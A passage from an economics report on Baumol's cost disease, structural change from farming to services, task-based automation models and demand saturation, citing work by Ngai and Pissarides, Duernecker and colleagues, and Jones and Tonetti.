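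Both sectors pay the same wage, because workers can move between them, and wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. Suppose productivity there grows 2 percent a year. An air conditioner then costs the same to make every year, since higher output per hour offsets higher wages. A concert costs 2 percent more every year, because nothing offsets the higher wages. After 35 years, the concert's price has doubled relative to the air conditioner's, although the musicians are no less efficient.

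What happens to growth depends on how customers respond. If they spend a fixed share of their budgets on each sector, no workers move, and the stagnant sector's output dwindles relative to the other's. Baumol's examples of such a retreat include handmade pottery and large country houses. If customers instead want the same ratio of concerts to air conditioners as before, workers have to move into the stagnant sector to supply them. With a constant workforce, growth is then:

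growth rate of output = g / (1 + K × e^(gt))

Here g is productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is the number of years, and K is the initial ratio of stagnant-sector to progressive-sector workers. Growth equals g times the progressive sector's share of workers, which keeps shrinking. If g is 4 percent and workers are evenly divided at first, the economy initially grows at 2 percent. After fifty years, 12 percent of workers remain in the progressive sector, and growth is just under 0.5 percent and approaching zero.

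### How spending moves when σ is below one

Real customers fall somewhere between these two cases. Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, cover the whole range with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and also add capital. In their model all industries pay the same for labour and capital and use them in the same proportions, so prices differ only because TFP does. The price of a slow-improving good therefore rises relative to a fast-improving one at a rate equal to the gap in TFP growth:

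growth of relative price = TFP growth of fast sector − TFP growth of slow sector

By the definition of σ, the slow good's relative quantity falls at σ times that rate. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so the two growth rates add up:

growth of relative spending on slow good = (1 − σ) × gap in TFP growth

When σ is below one, the price rises faster than the quantity falls, so the slow sector's share of spending grows. Its share of the workers making consumer goods grows along with it.

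Suppose productivity grows by 4 percent a year in one sector and 0.5 percent in another, and each starts with half of spending. National growth is 2.25 percent at first. Over fifty years, the price of the slow sector's product relative to the fast sector's rises to about 5.5 times its starting level.

| σ | Slow sector's share of spending after 50 years, % | National growth after 50 years, % a year |
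| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions, as in Baumol's second case) | 85 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.46 |

With σ at 0.5, people end up with 4.2 times as much of the fast good and 1.8 times as much of the slow one. Productivity in the slow sector rose by only 28 percent, so most of its extra output came from workers who moved in. Growth averages about 1.9 percent over the period and would fall gradually to 1.04 percent after another fifty years, but it cannot fall below the slow sector's 0.5 percent.

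With three sectors, manufacturing's share can rise and then fall under the same rule. An industry gains share when its TFP growth is below the national average. Suppose TFP grows by 2.5 percent a year in farming, 1.8 in manufacturing and 0.5 in services. When farming is 60 percent of the economy and the others are 20 percent each, the average is 1.96 percent, so manufacturing gains share. Once farming has shrunk to 10 percent and services have grown to 55, the average is about 1.16 percent, so manufacturing loses share.

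Ngai and Pissarides argue that Baumol was too pessimistic about growth. In their model, people keep investing, so manufacturing always employs some workers to make capital goods. Output grows at a constant rate, set by TFP growth in manufacturing, even as workers continue to move between industries.

But this constant rate depends on measuring output in units of manufactured goods. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, point out that statistical agencies don't measure GDP that way, and that growth on the same path slows when measured with an ordinary GDP index. In Ngai and Pissarides's own equations, average TFP growth falls when σ is below one. Capital goods also now include more than machines. If investment shifts toward services too, manufacturing can shrink without limit, and the lower bound on growth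 depends on how fast services productivity improves.

### From farms to factories to services

About half of American workers were in farming in 1870, and fewer than 2 percent are now. Manufacturing employed roughly a third of workers outside farming in the middle of the twentieth century and employs less than a tenth today. The share of workers in services grew throughout. Ngai and Pissarides's model reproduces these movements reasonably well, except that farming declined faster than it predicts. They suggest this is because people also want relatively less food as they get richer, an effect covered later in this report.

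Output shifted in the same direction. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2025), in *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change*, estimate that nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, fell from 24 percent of American GDP in 1947 to 9 percent in 2018. Services other than software, research and technical work rose from 53 to 68 percent. Changes in relative prices and rising incomes contributed about equally to this shift in consumer spending, while changes in taste contributed little.

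Durable goods also fell from 14 to 6 percent of GDP as companies switched from equipment to software, research and technical services, which rose from 4 to 13 percent. Foerster and colleagues attribute most of this switch to technical change that made those products more useful as inputs, so Baumol's mechanism was not the main reason. Some of the movement from goods to services therefore shifted spending toward products at the centre of the computer boom, which are not stagnant.

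Estimates of σ are low enough for cost disease to occur. Ngai and Pissarides compared prices and employment in 13 American consumer industries between 1977 and 2001. Their results suggest a value of about 0.3, though they caution that prices and employment influence each other. Duernecker and colleagues used a different method and data for 1947–2019, and estimated σ at 0.27 between goods and services as a whole.

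*Baumol's Diseases* (2008), by William Nordhaus, examines individual American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices, as Baumol predicted, and their real output fell relative to that of other industries. This rules out the extreme case in which customers buy fixed proportions regardless of price. But with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of around 0.3, customers cut back too little on what had become expensive to stop its share of spending from rising.

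Baumol was less successful at picking the stagnant industries. His 1967 paper used retailing as a main example. Supermarkets and self-service had already saved labour there, but he saw no scope for constant improvement. Duernecker and colleagues find that productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year in retailing and 2.8 percent in wholesaling between 1947 and 2019, well above the 1.2 percent average for services. Education fits his description better, with growth of 0.65 percent a year, as do hospitals and nursing homes, at 0.1 percent.

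Of the 37 service industries in the data, 15 switched between slow and fast growth from the first half of the period to the second. These made up only about a fifth of services output, so the division is fairly stable overall. But these switches weaken Baumol's claim that the nature of the work determines which industries can improve. Retailing looked like personal service until companies found ways to handle far more goods per worker.

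### The size of the drag

Nordhaus estimates that reallocation lowered annual productivity growth by 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points, depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues get smaller numbers. They calculated how fast productivity would have grown if each of 63 industries had kept its average 1948–52 share of the economy, then subtracted the actual growth rate to get the drag from reallocation.

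| Period | Actual TFP growth, % a year | TFP growth with early postwar shares, % a year | Drag on TFP growth, points | Drag on labour productivity growth, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1949–59 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 1959–69 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1969–79 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 1979–89 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1989–99 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
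| 2009–19 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1949–2019 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

(These figures cover the whole economy, including government, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures quoted earlier cover private business.)

Without seventy years of this drag, TFP in 2019 would have been 18 percent higher. These results differ from Nordhaus's for several reasons. His data stop in 2001, which leaves out two decades of modest drag. He measured productivity per hour, whereas Duernecker and colleagues adjusted hours for workers' skills. He also compared the first year's mix of industries with the last year's instead of with the actual mix along the way, which makes the drag look larger because the mix had moved furthest by the end.

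TFP growth fell by 0.77 points between 1949–69 and the 1980s, when the slowdown was at its worst. It would have fallen by 0.43 points if industry shares had stayed fixed, so reallocation accounts for a little over two-fifths of the drop. Between 1949–69 and 2009–19, however, TFP growth fell by almost 0.6 points whether or not the shares are fixed. Reallocation therefore explains practically none of the longer-run decline, which came from slower productivity growth within industries.

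The drag comes from spending moving from fast-improving industries to slow ones, and it has shrunk since the 1980s because the fast industries slowed down. Spending did not move back to them. Lashkari and Pearce found that output per hour in manufacturing hardly grew after 2010. If productivity growth in manufacturing recovered, some of the drag would probably return, though overall growth would still be higher than without the recovery.

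Part of the measured gap between industries could also be a side effect of reallocation. In 2014 Alwyn Young suggested that an expanding industry has to recruit people less suited to it, while a shrinking one keeps its best workers. The official figures would then understate productivity growth in services and overstate it in manufacturing. Poor measurement of quality can also understate growth in services. If expensive restaurants replace cheap ones and statisticians record the extra waiters but not the better meals, productivity appears to fall, and the official figures do show restaurant productivity falling by 0.5 percent a year. Both errors would make the true drag smaller than it appears in the table.

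### Why the further slowdown should be small

In Baumol's model, reallocation keeps slowing growth until it disappears. Duernecker and colleagues expect a much smaller slowdown, partly because the goods sector, which includes farming and construction, has already shrunk from 45 percent of the economy in 1947 to 20 percent in 2019. They project that it will fall to 11 percent by 2089. Productivity has grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster in goods than in services, so moving another 9 percent of the economy into services would lower annual growth by only about 0.07 points.

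The other reason is that services with slow productivity growth stopped gaining share of services output in the 1970s, even though their relative price began to climb faster. Duernecker and colleagues split services into progressive ones, such as telecommunications and air transport, where productivity grew by 2.35 percent a year, and stagnant ones, such as health care and education, where it grew by 0.33 percent. If σ between the two groups were as low as it is between goods and services, the stagnant group would gradually come to dominate services. Duernecker and colleagues estimate it at 1.03, so as stagnant services become relatively more expensive, buyers switch away from them just enough to keep spending shares roughly unchanged.

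Stagnant services are also luxuries: spending on them rises faster than income. Duernecker and colleagues confirmed both this pattern and the substitution between the two kinds of service in American household spending records from 1999 to 2015. The income and substitution effects nearly cancel, so the stagnant group's projected share of services in 2089 (60 percent) is about the same as its share in 1947 (59 percent).

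With the industry productivity growth rates of 1999–2019, labour productivity in the model grows by 0.81 percent a year in 2019–39 and 0.74 percent in 2069–89. Using industry growth rates from other periods changes the level of growth, but the slowdown is never more than about 0.1 percentage points. Even if stagnant services stop improving altogether, growth falls only from 0.73 to 0.65 percent.

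The estimate of 1.03 is too close to one to rely on stagnant and progressive services being substitutes, but the forecast doesn't depend on that. In a version with six kinds of service, the fitted elasticity parameters are all one or less, and growth falls from 0.87 to 0.73 percent. That decline is twice the original but still small. The assumption that each industry keeps improving at its past rate matters more. If retailing and telecommunications stopped improving, growth would fall by much more, even without reallocation.

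More recent work broadly supports a slower shift. Foerster and colleagues forecast that the move from goods to services will continue for the next two decades at a reduced pace. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag to diminish rapidly in the United States but not in Europe, where stagnant services have expanded greatly. Ageing could work against a slower shift in both places by raising demand for health and social care. *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026), an Irish study prompted by this concern, found some of Baumol's pattern in Europe, particularly in the prices of low-productivity industries.

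### Gains from moving to better work

Moving workers between industries can also raise growth. Baumol's argument concerns differences in productivity growth between industries, but industries also differ in output per worker. Someone who leaves a poor farm for a factory produces more straight away, even if productivity in both places never improves again.

The gain from workers leaving farms in the United States can be roughly estimated. Suppose a farm worker in 1870 produced half as much as any other worker. Half the workforce was on farms, so average output per worker was 75 percent of the level outside farming. By 1970 only about 4 percent of workers still worked on farms, which would put the average at 98 percent. That is a 31 percent rise over a century, or 0.27 points a year. If farm workers produced two-thirds as much as others, the gain falls to 0.17 points a year. The true figure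 could be lower still, because farm workers had less schooling, and moving to a city did not by itself give them the skills of the workers already there.

The farm gain was therefore about as large as the later drag from cost disease, but it had nearly run out by 1970. In this example, moving the last 4 percent of workers off farms would raise output by 2 percent only once. Labour productivity figures from Duernecker and colleagues show the last of these gains. In the 1950s, reallocation raised labour productivity growth by 0.08 percentage points a year despite the drag on TFP. It also appears to have raised growth by 0.20 points in the 1970s, but Duernecker and colleagues suspect that the oil shocks distorted that decade's figures.

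Falling barriers to talent also raised growth after 1950 by letting people move into work that suited them better. Jones's rough estimate of this gain is 0.3 percentage points a year, slightly more than the average drag on TFP from the shift toward slow-improving industries. If the estimate is about right, the gain offset the drag.

### What has to offset the drag

Cost disease alone would make growth fall, so something else must have offset it by a growing amount to keep growth near 2 percent. In the example with σ at 0.5, keeping national growth at 2.25 percent would require productivity growth in the fast sector to double, from 4 to about 8 percent a year, by the end of the fifty years. The increase has to be that large because faster progress also shrinks the sector's share of spending sooner. New fast-improving industries could also keep growth steady if they appeared often enough to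 replace those that had become so cheap that they made up little of total spending.

Industries did not speed up like this in the United States after 1949. With industry shares held fixed, average TFP growth was about 1.2 percent a year in the first two decades and did not exceed 0.84 percent in any later decade. Growth in income per person held up better mainly because of factors outside this mechanism, including longer schooling and women's move into paid work. The drag was also hard to see because a loss of 0.2 percentage points a year is well within the normal variation in growth from one decade to the next.

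The fixed-share figures are also evidence against the idea that computers sped up productivity growth in most industries while reallocation hid the gain. If that had happened, growth with fixed shares should have risen in the 1990s and 2000s, but it stayed below its level in the 1950s and 1960s. This test understates computing's contribution because it gives almost no weight to industries that barely existed in 1948–52. The economy's actual shares give software and electronics more weight, but actual TFP growth did not return to its early postwar rate either.

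In *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022) estimate that sector-specific causes account for about three-quarters of the long-run changes in American GDP growth. They track productivity and labour trends within each sector, and include the effect that a slowdown in a sector producing capital goods or materials has on its customers. A sector can therefore matter more for national growth than its share of output suggests. If productivity growth slows in an industry that makes machinery, every industry that buys the machinery also grows more slowly, even if no workers or customers move between industries.

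## Why automation so far has kept growth steady

Work can also shift toward slow-improving activities inside a single industry. A carmaker uses robots to weld and people to negotiate with suppliers, and it needs both to sell a car. Growth theorists call such activities tasks, and automation means machines take over a task from people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace automation back more than 200 years and count electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors as stages of it. Machines did more of the work after each stage, so if they also improve faster than people do, growth should have sped up.

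### Zeira's model and the record

The simplest version of this prediction comes from Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). Production takes a fixed list of tasks, of which people do some and machines do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one, so each task keeps the same share of total costs however cheap it gets. If all tasks matter equally and machines do a fraction m of them, output is (leaving out a scaling factor):

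Y = A × K^m × L^(1−m)

K is capital, L is labour and A is technology. The exponent m is also capital's share of income, so machines that do a third of the tasks earn a third of the income. Output per worker grows at the growth rate of A plus m times the growth rate of capital per worker. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, which gives:

growth of output per worker = growth of A / (1 − m)

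Automation raises m, so it should raise both growth and capital's share. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did about 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. With those figures, Zeira's model predicts that capital's share rose from 33 to 81 percent and annual growth from 2 to about 7 percent. In fact, growth stayed near 2 percent, and capital's share rose only from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023.

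Economic growth could have stayed level if growth in productivity, A, had slowed by just the right amount, but capital's share of income would still have risen. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) avoid predicting either faster growth or a rising capital share by adding new tasks that people do better than machines, so that the automated share of tasks, m, need not rise. Another way to avoid these predictions is to drop the assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one.

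### Tasks as weak links

Aghion and colleagues set σ below one, which makes every task a weak link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the theory is named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in record cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Perfecting the rest of the shuttle would not have saved it. Similarly, when σ is below one, unlimited output of most tasks still leaves total output finite because the remaining tasks limit it.

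A simple case shows how this changes the effects of automation. Machines do a fraction m of the tasks, and companies spread their capital evenly over those tasks and their workers evenly over the others. One unit of capital produces q units of a task, and one worker produces one unit. Then:

output of each machine task = q × K / m

output of each human task = L / (1 − m)

Y = [m × (qK/m)^(−s) + (1 − m) × (L/(1 − m))^(−s)]^(−1/s), where s = (1 − σ)/σ

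The exponent −s is negative, so a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the sum in brackets, and the scarce tasks determine the total. If capital and labour earn what they add to output, their incomes are in the ratio:

capital income / labour income = (m/(1 − m))^(1/σ) / (qK/L)^s

A higher m raises capital's share because capital earns income from more tasks. More or better machines raise qK/L, which lowers capital's share through Baumol's cost disease at the level of tasks.

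The table gives an example with σ at 0.5. At first machines do half the tasks, and effective capital per worker (qK/L) is 2.

| Change | Output per worker (start = 100) | Capital's share, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 33 |
| Machines do 60 percent of tasks instead of 50 | 110 | 53 |
| Effective capital per worker rises 2.25-fold | 123 | 18 |
| Both | 156 | 33 |

Automation and better machines together raise output by far more than the sum of their separate effects, and capital's share ends where it began. Automation alone spreads capital thinly across tasks, and improving the machines without automating more tasks adds output in tasks that were not limiting production.

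In Aghion and colleagues' version, investment adds machines but q stays the same. Machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. The growth rate follows from labour's share of income, which in this model is (1 − m)^(1/σ) × (Y/L)^s. The first part shrinks at a rate of x/σ, so the share can stay constant only if output per worker grows at:

growth of output per worker = x / (1 − σ)

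With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2 percent. After 70 years, machines have taken over more than half of the original tasks, and after another 70 years, half of the rest. Growth stays at 2 percent even though machines take over fewer tasks each year, because displaced workers move into the shrinking set of remaining tasks, which limit total output. In Zeira's model, by contrast, growth speeds up.

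Capital's share is still a problem, because it stabilizes only when machines do nearly everything. In the example, if capital grows only as fast as output and machines don't improve, increasing automation from 50 to 60 percent raises capital's share from 33 to 48 percent.

### Machines that also get better

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, solve this by letting machines improve at the tasks they already do. In an earlier draft, they call the result a "tug of war" between improvement and automation. Growth can then stay balanced while people still do a large part of the work. In the last row of the table, capital per worker rises by 56 percent, in line with output, and each unit of capital becomes 44 percent more productive. People still do 40 percent of the tasks, and capital still earns a third of income.

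Capital's share stays constant only if machines improve at the right speed. With σ at 0.5 and 1 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year, q must grow by 2 percent a year when machines do half the tasks, but by only 0.5 percent when they do 80 percent. If machines improve faster than that, capital's share falls, and if they improve more slowly, it rises.

Companies automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers, so automation spreads when machines improve or when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. But this does not guarantee a stable capital share. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve as companies gather data, and finds that the effect of automation dominates and capital's share grows if tasks are complements or only weak substitutes. Capital's share in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000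 to 42 percent in 2023, so the effect of automation seems to have dominated there too.

### Measuring automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use a richer version of this model to work out how much automation has contributed to growth. Their March 2026 version covers private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021 and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. Machines and people can improve at different rates in different tasks. The model keeps the list of tasks fixed, because adding a task that is a weak link could reduce output, and treats inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

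The accounting rests on one equation:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Human improvement is the growth in what a worker produces at a given task, and machine improvement is the same for a unit of capital. The baseline is human improvement plus every other source of TFP growth, such as better products or a better allocation of workers. Official statistics include TFP growth and capital's share, but not the baseline or the gap between machine and human improvement.

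Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from the growth of labour's productivity, which was 2.3 percent a year in private business, close to the growth of output per hour. Workers' concentration on fewer tasks added x/(1 − σ) to this growth. They put x at 1.7 percent a year and σ at 0.3, so concentration added about 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent a year. The gap is then (1.2 + 0.1) divided by capital's average share of 0.35, or 3.6 percentage points a year when calculated from unrounded figures.

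For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people kept. They base this on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, solving equations by hand takes people many hours, which makes it expensive, but computers do it easily. Walking and seeing come easily to people but were hard to build into machines. If the assumption holds, the baseline is at most −0.1 and the gap is at least 3.6 points.

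No official statistic records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. All the tasks existed in 1950, and people could in principle do them. The automated share is the average of these estimates over all tasks, equally weighted. In recent years it was about 50 percent in retailing and more than 85 percent in computer manufacturing.

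To measure automation's contribution, they calculated what TFP growth would have been if companies had automated no more tasks after the first year of data, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates.

| Sector | TFP growth, % a year | Remaining tasks automated, % a year | Machine improvement minus human improvement, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost without new automation, % (at least) |
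| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private business (from 1950) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87 |
| Farming (from 1950) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28 |
| Computers (from 1987) | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles (from 1987) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
| Retailing (from 1987) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Software (from 1987) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50 |

The 87 percent for private business is less surprising than it looks. If the set of automated tasks never changes, even infinitely productive machines can multiply output only by:

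(1/(1 − capital's share))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With capital's share at 35 percent and σ at 0.3, that is a gain of 20 percent. Over 73 years, that gain averages about 0.25 points a year, and subtracting 0.1 for the baseline leaves 0.15 points. Actual TFP rose about 2.4-fold, so this accounts for 13 percent of its growth. The other 87 percent had to come from using machines for more tasks.

On these estimates, automation was the main source of TFP growth. The automation rate in private business stayed near 2 percent a year, slowing slightly after 2000, so automation would not have made growth accelerate. This supports Jones's suggestion that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing. The historical accounting does not explain why the automation rate was so stable. If better machines come from research, and ideas get harder to find, keeping the rate constant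 would have required more and more researchers.

### How automation can account for none of growth or most of it

Another definition counts only what a company saves at the moment it switches a task from a worker to a machine, and by that definition automation contributed nothing. Suppose a task costs $30 when a worker does it and $40 when a machine does, and the machine's cost falls by 4 percent a year. After about seven years the machine also costs $30, and the company switches but saves nothing that day. All the savings come later, as the machine keeps getting cheaper. Ten years after the switch the machine costs about $20, while the worker would cost more than $30 if wages have risen.

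Jones and Tonetti prove for the whole economy that switching a task from labor to machines adds nothing to TFP growth by itself, as long as costs change smoothly, because companies switch exactly when the two methods cost the same. Growth accounting then attributes the later savings to better machines. But better machines only produce savings in tasks that have been automated, which is why stopping new automation in 1950 would remove most of the growth.

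Jones and Tonetti compare this to the role of new companies. Companies such as Apple and Google contributed almost nothing to growth in their first year, but if every company founded since 1900 counts as new, new companies account for nearly all growth. Similarly, the industries in the table lose less than private business as a whole mainly because their automation stops in 1987, which leaves fewer years for losses to build up. Farming loses only 28 percent despite its early date, partly because its capital share was already high.

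The result of zero and the large gap between machines and people both depend on smooth switching. If a machine is much cheaper than a worker as soon as it can do the task, switching saves money. The simple model with a single q describes that case, and the same figures break down very differently under it. The automated share of tasks grew by about 1.2 percent a year, so spreading capital over more tasks should have lowered capital's measured productivity by about 1.8 percent a year. In the official data it fell by only 1.0 percent a year, which means machines improved by about 0.8 percent a year. Switching then accounts directly for about 1 point of the 1.2 points of TFP growth.

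Jones and Liu's manufacturing estimates, which Jones and Tonetti summarise, also show that machines have improved very little at given tasks since 1960. Automation is important on either reading, but the evidence that machines improved much faster than people is weaker, because many inventions probably beat workers by a wide margin as soon as they were usable.

### How readily one task replaces another

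All of these results hold only if σ between tasks is below one. Economists rarely estimate σ directly, but they have often estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. That elasticity should be higher than σ, because a company facing expensive labour can automate more tasks as well as adjust how much of each task it uses. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 survey by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, whose preferred estimate is 0.3, along with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young (2025) and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021). If these are upper limits, σ is well below one, but they do not narrow it down much further.

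Computer chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and nearly every business uses computers. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. The fall suggests that σ is below one, especially since new uses of computers should have raised the share. People are the scarce part of most work that involves computers. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

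The size of the fall does not reveal σ, because computers were taking over new tasks at the same time. Suppose computing became 10 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else, with σ at 0.3 and no new uses. The share would have dropped from 4.3 to about 0.8 percent in 23 years. It fell much less than that, so new uses must have made up much of the difference. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these figures in December 2024, before much of the spending on AI data centres.)

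Using a single σ for all tasks is also a simplification. Duernecker and colleagues found a σ of 0.27 between goods and services but about 1 between two kinds of service, and tasks probably vary at least as much.

The results depend heavily on σ. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and found that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated 134 percent of TFP growth, so TFP would have fallen. At 0.3 the loss is 87 percent, and at 0.1 it is 57 percent. They may since have chosen a lower value, because *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a July 2026 critique by Bayesian Investor, gives their σ as 0.2. That would put the loss between 57 and 87 percent and the gap between machines and people at a little under 3 percentage points a year.

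### If the automation rate is wrong

The automation rate matters even more than σ. When Jones and Tonetti halve it, the lower limit on how much faster machines improved than people in private business drops from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. The baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 points, which is nearly all of TFP growth. Machines might still have improved faster than people, but the data would no longer show it. For software, the lower limit becomes negative.

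An error of that size would be easy to make. The true rate would be half the measured one if machines did about 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, or if they already did about 65 percent in 1950 instead of 33 percent. Either figure would be hard to rule out from a list of 100 tasks. The answer also depends on how finely ChatGPT divides the work, since listing management as one task instead of ten raises the automated share. Its instructions for the car industry include considering "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the farming version.

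In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers could change. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random error, but not a bias that affects every run, such as a tendency to list the best-known examples of automated tasks.

The baseline itself suggests that the measured rate is too high. Elsewhere in the paper, Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at given tasks by 0.5 percent a year. With a baseline of −0.1, everything else that affects TFP must then have reduced it by 0.6 percent a year since 1950. They suggest that capital and labour may have become less well allocated. But Jones himself roughly estimates that better allocation of talent added 0.3 points a year to growth over the same period.

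Adding human improvement of 0.5 points to that gain of 0.3 gives a baseline of 0.8. With σ at 0.3, this implies that companies automated about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent, and machines did about 69 percent of tasks by 2023. If the calculation's limits are close to the true values, machines improved only about 1.1 points a year faster than people. Stopping automation in 1950 would then have reduced TFP growth by at most a third, and the remaining growth would have come from people and businesses getting better at the work in other ways.

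## Demand saturation and the search for new wants

Better machines and methods let an economy produce more, but people have to want the extra output. Demand for a good is saturated when people have about as much of it as they want, so their spending on it stops rising with income. Economists use this idea to support two different claims. One is that demand levels off for each good separately, and spending moves on to other goods. The other is that total demand levels off, so people choose more leisure as they get richer, or spend too little to keep everyone employed.

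### Engel curves and Pasinetti's objection

In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel studied the budgets of working families in Saxony and found that the share of income spent on food falls as income rises. Economists now plot spending on any good against income, with prices held constant, and call the result an Engel curve. A good's income elasticity is the percentage rise in purchases when income rises by 1 percent. A good with an elasticity below one is a necessity and takes a shrinking share of the budget as people get richer, while a luxury has an elasticity above one and takes a growing share.

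American budgets have changed as Engel's law predicts. Food fell from 28 percent of spending in 1950 to 14 percent in 2000, while services rose from 22 to 44 percent (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2008, *Structural change, Engel's consumption cycles and Kaldor's facts of economic growth*). This shift probably also explains why farming shrank faster than Ngai and Pissarides's price-based model predicts.

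The economist Luigi Pasinetti argued in the 1960s that Engel's law undermined the growth models of the time, in which all parts of the economy grow at the same rate. Technical progress makes people richer, and richer people do not increase their demand for everything equally, so the parts of the economy cannot all grow at the same rate. Pasinetti wrote in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that growth theorists had studied production and "entirely forgotten the other half of economic reality".

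But growth can be uneven across industries without being slow overall. Suppose farm productivity doubles and people want only 20 percent more food. Farming then needs 60 percent of its former workers, and the other 40 percent can make something else. Overall growth slows only if nobody wants what they could make, or if productivity in their new industries rises more slowly than it did in farming.

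### How many new goods steady growth needs

Aoki and Yoshikawa (1999), in *Demand Creation and Economic Growth*, present a model in which demand saturation, rather than diminishing returns to capital, is the main limit on growth. Sales of each product grow quickly at first and then level off, so the economy keeps growing only if companies introduce new products. Yoshikawa and Ando (2015), in *Product Innovation and Economic Growth Part IV*, argue that the output of every good follows this S-shaped path, and that growth in a rich economy will therefore fall to zero without new goods.

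Foellmi and Zweimüller work out how many new goods are enough. Households in their model rank all possible goods by urgency, starting with food. They buy the most urgent goods in the largest quantities and add less urgent ones as they get richer. If every good costs 1 per unit, a household that buys N kinds of good buys this much of good number i:

quantity of good i = s × [1 − (i/N)^h]

Here s is the quantity at which the household wants no more of a good, and h, which lies between zero and one, measures how quickly urgency falls further down the list. Adding up the quantities of all N goods gives:

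total spending = s × N × h/(1 + h)

Since s and h are constant, the growth condition is:

growth of spending = growth of N

With h at 0.5, for example, the average good always sells at a third of its saturation level, so spending can grow by 2 percent a year only if the number of goods also grows by 2 percent. When a household buys 100 kinds of good, its purchases of good number 25 are at half their saturation level, and a 10 percent rise in income raises them by about 5 percent. Seventy years later, when the household buys 400 kinds, its purchases of good number 25 have reached three-quarters of that level, and another 10 percent rise in income raises them by less than 2 percent. Every good changes from a luxury to a necessity in this way, while total spending grows steadily.

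Growth would not stop as soon as new goods stopped appearing. In this example, households could triple their spending just by buying more of the existing goods, enough for about 55 years of growth at 2 percent a year. With h at 0.77, the value Foellmi and Zweimüller use in their illustration, growth could continue for about 42 years. A decade or two with few new products might therefore do little visible harm.

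In a second version of the model, companies invent the new goods, and a fixed number of researchers raises the number of goods by a constant percentage every year. Romer made the same assumption, and Bloom and colleagues' evidence on research productivity counts against it. Expectations can also affect growth in this version. If companies expect incomes to rise quickly, they expect a larger market for new products and so invent more of them, which can make the expectation come true. Under some conditions, the same economy could settle into either fast or slow growth.

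The condition on N is hard to test because nobody knows how to count goods the way the model requires. A smartphone could count as one new good, a better telephone, or a dozen new goods combined in one device. Without an independent count, economists can always attribute a slowdown to too few new goods.

Steady growth may also need fewer new goods than this model implies. Horii (2025) shows in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that introducing the same number of new goods each year can keep measured growth constant, because statisticians calculate growth one year at a time, using current prices and spending. Suppose goods less than ten years old always take 20 percent of spending and their sales volumes rise by 10 percent a year, while sales of older goods are flat. Measured growth is then 2 percent every year, although no good's sales grow for more than a decade.

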